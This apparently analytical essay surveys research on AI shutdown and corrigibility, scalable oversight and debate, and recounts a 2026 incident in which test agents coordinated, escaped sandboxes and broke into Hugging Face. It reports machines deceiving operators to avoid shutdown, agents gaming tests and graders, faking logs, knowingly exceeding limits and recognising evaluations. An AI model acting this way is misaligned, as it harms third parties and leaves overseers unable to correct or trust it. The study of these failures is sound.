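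| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting pays while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never pays |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for human approval, and it loses something if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The same might apply to a superhuman machine and adults. The machine would have less reason to wait because it would be better at predicting the consequences of its actions, and people would find those actions harder to judge.

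Later work makes the game more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do, whatever it believes and however the human errs. Nayebi describes a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues, who gave the robot and the human different information. Surprisingly, telling the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot less inclined to wait.

The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about what its goal should be. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described how this assumption could fail. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off when people objected to the drugs, because it would be uncertain only about how to produce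 satisfaction, not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

### Why a shutdown button is hard to design

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study a simple case, a machine that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. The machine should do its job until people press the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent nor provoke a press, and any systems it builds should obey the button too.

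The obvious solution, giving the machine points for shutting down when someone presses the button, can also give it an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance of a press. The machine's expected score is then 7. If it diverted some effort from the job to deceiving its operators, so that finishing was worth only 9 points but the chance of a press fell to 10%, its expected score would rise to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the programmers raised the reward for shutting down to 16, the machine would have the opposite incentive. Its expected score would be 13 if it left the button alone, but 15.3 if it gave up one point of work to raise the chance of a press to 90%. It might even do something harmful to make people press the button.

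A better scheme adjusts the shutdown reward so that, on average, the machine gets exactly what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. It then has nothing to gain by paying to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues show that this scheme, called utility indifference, still has two flaws:

* **New systems.** A machine that writes software for heavy construction equipment will not spend any effort on making the equipment obey the button. The scheme compensates it in full even if the equipment keeps running after a press.
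* **Bad news.** Suppose that the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press rises to 10. The machine now expects 10 points however the coin lands.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves similar results from weaker conditions, without assuming that the machine maximises a score. He considers machines that have consistent preferences, think at least one step ahead and attach no importance to the act of tampering itself. Such a machine will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

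That leaves the possibility of a machine with no preference either way. Thornley shows why this is difficult, using the example of a machine that discovers facts. To be useful, it has to prefer finding more facts to finding fewer in a run of a given length. If it can find from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 possible pairs of short and long runs. If the machine can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, each short run can equal at most one long run, so it can be indifferent about at most six pairs. In each of the other 30 it prefers one length, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button. Patience is part of what makes a machine useful for long projects, but Thornley also proves that the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

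He hopes to use the theorems to find a solution, since a machine that breaks one of their conditions might leave the button alone. One condition that might be dropped is that the machine can compare any two outcomes. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, even if the pay in either rose slightly. A machine could likewise have no preference between long and short runs, even if one of them improved slightly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such gaps in preference with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

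According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this by training simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without favouring long or short games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game. Thorstad objects that such an agent would often decline to extend the game even if it could then collect far more coins. This problem arises only where a machine can influence how long it runs, but that could include much of the long-term work that people would want from it.

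Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show much danger. A dog may prefer to keep what it has found in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running and still shut down when asked, because the request could be evidence that continuing might be disastrous. If it cared about human wishes, it would also have a reason not to tamper with the button. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a machine to have a strong and general enough aversion to tampering. The two disagree mainly about what training produces, which the theorems do not address.

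*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues that a trained machine can be likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. It assumes that the machine is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. If one of these goals favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state to which the machine can keep returning gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The new goal favours staying on if the machine is patient enough. When there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority. Thorstad replies that training doesn't treat all these goals alike. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one before. This is a good objection to counting every goal equally, but it doesn't settle how a trained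 system would generalise about shutdown.

Other designs change the machine's priorities. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes a machine whose final goal is to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. But it might threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down sooner. Nayebi ranks five goals: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, his machine waits even if it is certain that an action is good, because waiting outranks the task.

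Nayebi proves that this design meets all the requirements of Soares and colleagues within his model, and that the chance of failure stays small if the machine learns the five goals accurately enough. For a single decision, his proof requires a limit on the machine's largest error in any situation. Developers can measure the average error on examples they have, but can't easily find the largest error in situations they have never seen. He also shows that obedience alone does not guarantee good results. People benefit if they reliably switch the machine off when its plan would do more harm than good, so they still have to recognise a bad plan.

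### Safety with a proof attached

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls for safety assurance for AI comparable to the rigorous certification that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass. It argues that testing alone cannot provide this, because testers can miss a fault and a system could behave differently if it recognised the test. The proposed approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

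The verifier may be the easiest part to improve. Dalrymple and colleagues think that progress in automated theorem proving could make proofs much easier to produce. The specification is harder because somebody has to define harm. Developers can specify that a robot must not collide with anyone, but to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, they would need to define harm and predict what each person would do with the advice.

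The world model is the greatest difficulty. Engineers can write accurate ones for aircraft controllers, but an AI that advises governments or designs medicines would need a model that included people, economies and living cells. Even with perfect knowledge of physics, a verifier couldn't determine whether a molecule was toxic without detailed facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of human behaviour, and the verifier would check safety for every case in it. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but makes it harder to show that any useful action is safe.

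A proof that an AI system is safe is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should stay safe with probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability over a thousand steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000. The guarantee also depends on knowing ε, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

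They answer that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. A machine's understanding of the world might also take a form that people could not inspect or trust.

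None of these designs describes today's frontier models. Developers produce them by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody writes down a ranked list of goals or a set of preferences that a theorem could start from. Developers can try to train in the right properties, but so far they rely mainly on tests to find out whether they succeeded. A theorem also cannot supply the human error rate e, which depends on how well people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can judge work they could not have done themselves.

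## Can people check work they could not have done?

In the off-switch game, a machine has reason to wait for human approval only if people misjudge its proposals rarely enough. How often people make such mistakes depends partly on the kind of work. Finding the two large primes that someone multiplied together can take a computer longer than a human lifetime, but anyone who has the two primes can check them with a single multiplication. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, an overseer can supervise a far more capable worker.

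### Where checking is easier than doing

Mathematical proof is the best case, provided somebody writes the proof in a form that software can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, the language later used to check the Riemann Hypothesis, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

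People checking the results in Lean only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Specialists have to read the proofs of the other results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that this can take months or years for a major result, while the model needed about three hours of heavy computing for an average one. OpenAI provided Lean proofs for all ten results it published in August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but it had far fewer to formalise then.

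A faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. One of the October manuscripts claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The November proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis implies this claim, but doesn't show whether the October argument was valid. An overseer who rewards correct answers may therefore also reward faulty reasoning.

Programs are harder to check. Tests run in seconds and can reveal wrong answers, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. An AI system can also write code that passes the tests without doing the job. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues.

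Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if there is a clear way to verify success, and fuzzy if there isn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The difficult tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Other physicists took decades to correct the mistake through experiments and new theories.

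Choosing a research direction and deciding what an experiment implies are both fuzzy tasks of this kind. Long plans are also hard to judge by their results. A government has to accept or reject advice on a 20-year energy programme long before the results arrive, and even after they arrive, it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Scalable oversight means using weaker overseers, human or machine, to judge the work of stronger systems. Because no AI outperforms people at everything, researchers test methods for doing this on stand-ins. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model represents the human teacher and a stronger model represents the superhuman student. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. The strong model might copy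 the mistakes, or it might use the labels to work out what the task is and then do it better than its teacher, because it already has much of the knowledge it needs.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model would score if it were trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

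Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether AI could find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. Both models were small and open, and the student was about eight times as large as the teacher. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The copies' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

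The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. They found some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. On coding problems, where the student was supposed to learn from its weak teacher, the agents ran the code and read off the right answer. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

People supervising a superhuman system would be in a worse position than an experimenter, because they would lack correct answers to questions beyond them and so could not calculate the share of the gap recovered. Their mistakes might also do more harm than a small model's. A capable student model may ignore scattered errors, but if its teachers always make the same error, it could learn that error as part of the task.

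### Letting two systems argue

Debate uses one capable system to expose the mistakes of another. Two AI debaters defend different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge may recognise a flaw once a debater points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

In an early test by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this study and two similar ones, which compared debate with questioning a single adviser. The experimenters gave the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time, and judges were then less accurate than after a debate. In one study with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually has only one adviser too. However, Khan's judges lacked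 information rather than ability, since they could have understood the text if they had seen it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to testing a gap in ability, because its questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries require expert knowledge. This 2026 study also recorded what the judges believed before each debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, and if debate had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. After debate, they were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that change is 1.0, so the data provide no evidence for it.

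When weaker AI models judged, the effects ranged from significant improvement to a decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of using debate to decide which answers to reward in training. It also cites earlier research in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented flaws.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of a long argument. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of these claims is false. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim amounts to finding a factor, which may be beyond any computer. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't show the judge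 where.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover then has to pick a step and argue that the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, which implies that about one is false. One false claim is enough to undermine the argument. The prover can't easily attack the estimates, because it doesn't know which claim is false either.

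Under this protocol, an honest debater can provably win with about as much computing effort as its opponent. The proof assumes that the right answer is supported by an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities of its steps. Debate also relies on the judge to decide the simplest steps correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for safety research, where one of the simplest steps might be to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, which even experts can disagree about.

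### When the gap grows

Most of these experiments test one or two gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H−G)/400)).

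A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles in each game. From the way these ratings rose with general ability, they calculated an overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points above it:

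| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Which side gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is defending the right answer | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

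In Backdoor Code and Wargames, the overseer does little better than the 9% that an ordinary Elo contest would give. The result for debate is much higher, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates already assume that the overseer can work in stages, using each system it has successfully checked to check a stronger one, and chooses the best number of stages.

The detailed results are somewhat less discouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, though more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers succeeded more often because they wrote more working backdoors, but they were no better at hiding them.

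These success rates are estimates from fitted curves, not direct observations. The games are simple, and the models were instructed to deceive. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which isn't the same as intelligence. The comparison with 9% is useful mainly as a warning that being the overseer gives the weaker party little advantage.

### Could AI do the checking?

If people are too slow or not capable enough to check a system, other AI systems could help, and could also research how to make their successors safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do such research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed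 training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip.

A separate program then measured how far each method had moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. It used three to five public tests of the fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one test. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading methods improved on the original model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

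For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. For each of the seven faults they covered, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues add that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

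The agents had a well-defined target because people had already built the tests. According to Anthropic, designing trustworthy evaluations could replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, an agent tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

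### Who checks the checker?

The monitor in that experiment was also Claude Opus 4.8. A second copy can catch a careless mistake, but it may share the first copy's blind spots. The circularity objection to AI oversight is that if people can't judge the AI doing the work, they may not be able to judge the AI checking it either. Adding another AI to check the checker doesn't solve this, because people would then have to judge that one.

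More evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and each would declare the system safe if it were false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to contain many such hidden dependencies, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model.

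They also argue that errors in research done by AI could be harder to notice than human errors, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that people miss. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test. These errors could happen even if the AI isn't deliberately sabotaging the research.

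Supporters of AI oversight reply that people can extend trust in small steps. They begin with a system that they can check themselves and use it to help check a slightly more capable one. If that system passes, it helps check the next. The method developed by Engels and colleagues shows when this could work. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, because catching a deception is easier than carrying one out. Suppose also that the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that skill in both roles rises in line with general ability:

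| Steps | Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Chance that a single step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, but more checks have to succeed, so four steps are better than one or eight. Even with four steps, the chain fails two times out of three. A larger advantage for the overseer would improve the odds. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent. The small-steps plan therefore depends on checking being easier than deceiving at every level of ability. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a blind spot that one system passes on to the next could defeat several checks in a row.

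Chen and colleagues carried out something close to one such step. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was two points above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is encouraging for a small capability gap, but the audit covered only faults people already knew to look for.

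People can also still understand the methods that AI research agents propose. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most that the chain could break without anyone noticing. In most sciences, later experiments reveal earlier mistakes, but here a company could rely on a mistaken safety assessment and put a dangerous system to work, perhaps even to assess its own successor, before anyone found the error. They recommend research on how to combine related pieces of evidence and on whether training on easy-to-check tasks carries over to hard ones.

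### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have tested overseers on open-ended work by a system far more capable than they are. The experiments described here used questions with known answers, games with clear winners, or faults for which tests already existed. To score an overseer, an experimenter has to know when the overseer is wrong, and nobody could reliably know that about work no person can judge.

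Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight by having non-experts oversee work that specialists can judge, or by having AI agents work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. They also propose having one AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and asking reviewers to find them with AI help. If the reviewers missed many of the errors, that would be strong evidence against relying on the same method for more capable systems. Finding most of them would be weaker evidence for the method, because a more capable AI might hide errors that the experimenters would never think to plant.

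## What have today's systems shown about control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident left an unusually detailed public record of agents acting outside their limits, though nobody had planned it as an experiment in control. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, covers what the agents did and how the company responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

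### What the agents were supposed to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days.

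Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

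The agents could discuss their tasks because they all installed software from the same server, where they found a way to leave notes. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the research paper on the test and concluded that a grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, although OpenAI ran no such check.

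### The break-in and the missed warnings

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's live systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

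About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards.

The warning signs began two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
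| 26 May | Several reached the internet against the rules | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | They scanned OpenAI's research network | An alarm went off, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use crashed the shared server | Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
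| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | They took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alarm led OpenAI to stop the test and link its agents to the attack |

OpenAI thus took nine days to discover that its own agents were behind the break-in. By then, ten weeks had passed since the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed.

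The investigators couldn't establish why most of the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven of the main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Nobody at OpenAI had yet made the connection between the agents and Hugging Face, so overseers didn't shut the agents down to stop the attack.

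### Faults in the test and knowing violations

OpenAI's staff made ordinary mistakes. They accidentally gave agents impossible tasks, let them share a server that didn't keep users apart, and restarted the tests soon after finding that agents had taken over the server. If the agents had simply used access that was open to them, without recognising a boundary, the incident would show little about whether AI systems respect limits.

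An early account in Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning contradicts the first claim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it".

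A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using Hugging Face's systems but decided not to delete or reboot anything. A third, which had found a way to send email, asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

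The two reports differ slightly about motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled the main motive as learning about the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30, but they didn't check these labels carefully. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Many also worked for the group, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

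OpenAI traced this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems, and their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious. OpenAI therefore concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

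OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But none of these is rare by itself. Large sets of tasks often contain broken ones, and developers train models to persist and cooperate.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. The problem isn't confined to one company, but the count of 44 doesn't show how common it is, because nobody has published the number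 of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Reading a model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, another program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and alerts people to signs of trouble.

The Hugging Face agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though at least 20% of those studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may therefore never have learned to expect a grader to read it.

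The incident is poor evidence that monitoring fails, because OpenAI read most of this reasoning only afterwards. In July, it mainly monitored the coding agents that its staff used, and monitored much less of its research. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its detection after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check the estimate. A fairer test would use a kind of misconduct that the monitor's designers had never seen.

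The record of agents' actions was less reliable than the record of their reasoning. Agents had faked commands or results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two reports may describe different logs. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and they acknowledge that they could have missed more convincing ones.

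The investigators also had far more to read than they could manage, since a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. They spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, for example, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

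This investigation illustrates the circularity objection to AI oversight. The investigators needed AI to do the work in the time they had. They could reconstruct the overall story and check selected passages, but they had to take much of the AI's analysis on trust. In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators predicts that such investigations will get harder.

The terms of the investigation also limited what outsiders could conclude. OpenAI set the period the investigators examined and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had developed in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved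 and analyse their training data.

### When a model recognises a test

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says evaluation awareness is already affecting tests. In a November lecture, he said that AI systems adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

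Safety tests provide less evidence about real use when a model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent safety trials without a failure. A tester could normally be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. But if the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 300 show how it behaves in real use. With the same confidence, the tester could then conclude only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. If it recognised every trial, the results would put no limit on its failure rate in real use. Testers rarely know what share of trials a model has recognised, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

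The Hugging Face agents detected that they were in a test but still misbehaved, and they tried to produce a record that would satisfy the grader they expected. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort results even when it doesn't prevent misconduct, because it directs a model's effort towards whatever the model expects to be checked.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents receive, including instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A separate program that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

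### How much comfort to take from the rest of the record

Most of the agents in July never appeared on the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000, the lowest number that fits its description, about 6% took part. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and cut off access before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the research model and locked away the files needed to run it.

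These are successes for control, but a low average rate of misconduct can be misleading when many agents work at once. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. In July, hundreds of agents built on one agent's discovery. Besides agents that rarely misbehave, a developer therefore needs barriers that keep one agent's discovery from reaching the rest. Similarly, a hundred times as many runs would return the expected number of break-ins to its level before the hundredfold improvement.

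### A takeover in miniature or a security failure?

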